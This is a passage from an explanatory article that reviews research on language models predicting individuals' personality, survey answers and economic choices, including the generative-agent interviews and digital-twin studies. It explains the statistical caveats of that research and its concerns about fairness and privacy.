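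That increase was only 8%, however, and an ordinary regression would exaggerate correlations in the same way. Suppose neuroticism correlates with anxiety at 0.56, and the best regression on the 20 answers gives predictions that correlate with anxiety at 0.70. The predicted anxiety scores contain only the part of anxiety that the 20 answers can reveal. Their correlation with neuroticism is therefore

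0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

which is 43% too strong. Real anxiety also depends on a person's job, health and much else that the Big Five answers leave out. The exaggeration may thus come mostly from missing information about people rather than from an unusually clear view of them.

Liu and colleagues also studied the models' written reasoning. The models typically turned the 20 numbers into a character sketch, such as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic", and based their answers on it. Models given only the sketch did nearly as well as models given only the numbers, and models given both did best.

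The sketches seem to lose detail within each trait. Liu and colleagues had other language models estimate how much weight the reasoning gave to each of the 20 answers, then compared these estimates with the weights in a statistical model fitted to the real data. Agreement was 0.98 for the five traits but only 0.21 for the individual items. For example, the reasoning took account of neuroticism when predicting anxiety, but did not reliably give the most weight to the neuroticism items that matter most.

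### Two hours with each of 1,052 Americans

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views on society. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, filled in the BFI and played five economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

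GPT-4o received a person's whole transcript, answered survey questions as that person, and chose the same answer they had given 69% of the time. The participants themselves repeated only 81% of their answers after two weeks, so Park and colleagues divided 69% by 81% and reported a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85.

The adjustment makes sense because nobody can fully predict answers that people change from one fortnight to the next. But a forecaster can still be right more often than people repeat their own answers, which puts normalised accuracy above 1. Suppose someone answers "yes" nine times in ten, independently each time. They will repeat their previous answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.10 (0.90 ÷ 0.82).

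A forecaster can get some answers right by predicting that everyone will give the most common answer to each question. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and added the score for this method. They also tried giving the model a person's survey answers, except those it had to predict.

| Prediction | Correct survey answers | Divided by people's own consistency |
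|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the individuals scores 0.75. Using the interview closes half of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, and using the interview and survey answers together closes two-thirds. This is still a considerable improvement, especially as the interviews contain direct answers to only about one survey question in ten. For about four in ten, the answer can be inferred from the interview. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

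A two-hour interview may be longer than necessary. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The Big Five results include both a correlation and an average error on the five-point scale:

| Prediction | Correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average for everyone | | 0.65 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 0.73 | 0.65 |
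| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Opus 5.5 with both | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| The same people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.30 |

With only demographic information, Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73 but an average error no better than that of someone who gave everyone the sample average. Both figures can be right because Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across each person's traits rather than across people. Here is an invented example:

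| Trait | Ana | Ben | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Neuroticism | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Openness | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with the prediction | 0.77 | 0.84 | |

The prediction is identical for Ana and Ben, but it still correlates well with each person's answers because both, like most people, rate themselves higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism. The average errors are therefore more informative here, and they show that interviews and survey answers gave the model some information about individuals.

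Neither helped with the economic games, in which people divided or invested money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average errors were between 0.27 and 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. On average, the simulated players chose closer to what would maximise their earnings than real people did. People may describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act when generosity costs them money.

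Three of the researchers, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, have since co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker predictions of individuals. A digital twin is a language model instructed to answer as one real person, based on data about them. Each twin in this research was GPT-4.1 given a person's answers to more than 500 questions, 279 of them about personality. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies, in which 1,784 took part, and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

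| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, the twins' accuracy of 0.748 means an average error of about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.6 for GPT-4.1 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629, so this measure makes predictions look better than they are.

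The 500 answers improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Peng and colleagues point out that a twin can correctly predict which of two people feels less in control and still be off by a point on both people's ratings.

Predictions with a correlation of 0.20 put two people in the right order only about 56% of the time. Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 at its least random setting.

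Park and colleagues' correlation of 0.86 can't be fairly compared with the twins' correlation, because theirs is calculated across traits and the twins' is calculated across people. But Park and colleagues' simulations also clearly beat the group average for survey answers and the Big Five, whereas the twins barely beat a model given no information about the person.

The difference probably comes largely from the questions. Park and colleagues' model was given a person's answers to other questions from the same survey, and attitudes to related issues tend to go together. The twins were tested on new situations, including some experiments in which different people saw different material. A person's extraversion score only weakly predicts whether they will share a particular article. The twins did better on personality-related outcomes, with a correlation of 0.56 for lack of control.

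Trait scores are also easier to predict than single answers because they combine several items. Suppose a model's prediction correlates at 0.25 with each of nine items, and the items correlate with each other at 0.3. Its correlation with their total is

9 × 0.25 / √(9 + 72 × 0.3) = 0.41

The model has the same information about the person in both cases, but the chance influences on single answers partly cancel out in the total. This helps explain why Wright and colleagues found moderate agreement from brief recordings while the twins did poorly with hundreds of answers.

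The twins' answers were also too close to GPT-4.1's default answers, which it gave without personal information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the default answers by 0.18 on average and from the real people's answers by 0.25. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Park and colleagues found the same problem when Opus 5.5 had only demographic information. Its survey answers agreed with its generic answers 75% of the time and with the real person's 61% of the time. When it also had the interview and survey answers, it agreed with its generic answers 64% of the time and with the person's 73% of the time. Rich information can therefore overcome a model's defaults, at least for familiar survey questions. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models Peng and colleagues used, and nobody has tried it on their 164 outcomes, so the choice of model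 may account for some of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Assessing individuals

Wright and colleagues encourage psychologists to use language models more widely for assessment, because people can describe themselves in their own words and scoring requires no special training. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, writing that nobody should use their models to identify individuals, make diagnoses or support high-stakes decisions without proper validation, ethical oversight and human review. Their best result was a correlation of 0.72. An employer who used scores this accurate to choose the more conscientious of two applicants would still choose the wrong one about one time in four.

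Errors may also be larger for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. Park and colleagues also found gaps between groups, but these were smaller when the model had interviews and survey answers instead of only demographics. The gap between education groups, for example, fell from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7. Some of the gap may reflect differences in how consistently people answer, as the education groups' own consistency over two weeks differed by 3.5 points. The University of Michigan notes that Wright and colleagues did not test whether their results differ by age, gender or race.

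A transcript detailed enough to simulate someone is also sensitive. Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and the participants consented only to academic research. Researchers can apply for access to the answers to the fixed questionnaires, with identifying details removed. These controls protect people who agreed to a two-hour interview, but they don't cover the Facebook posts from which GPT-4 could already roughly estimate personality in 2023.
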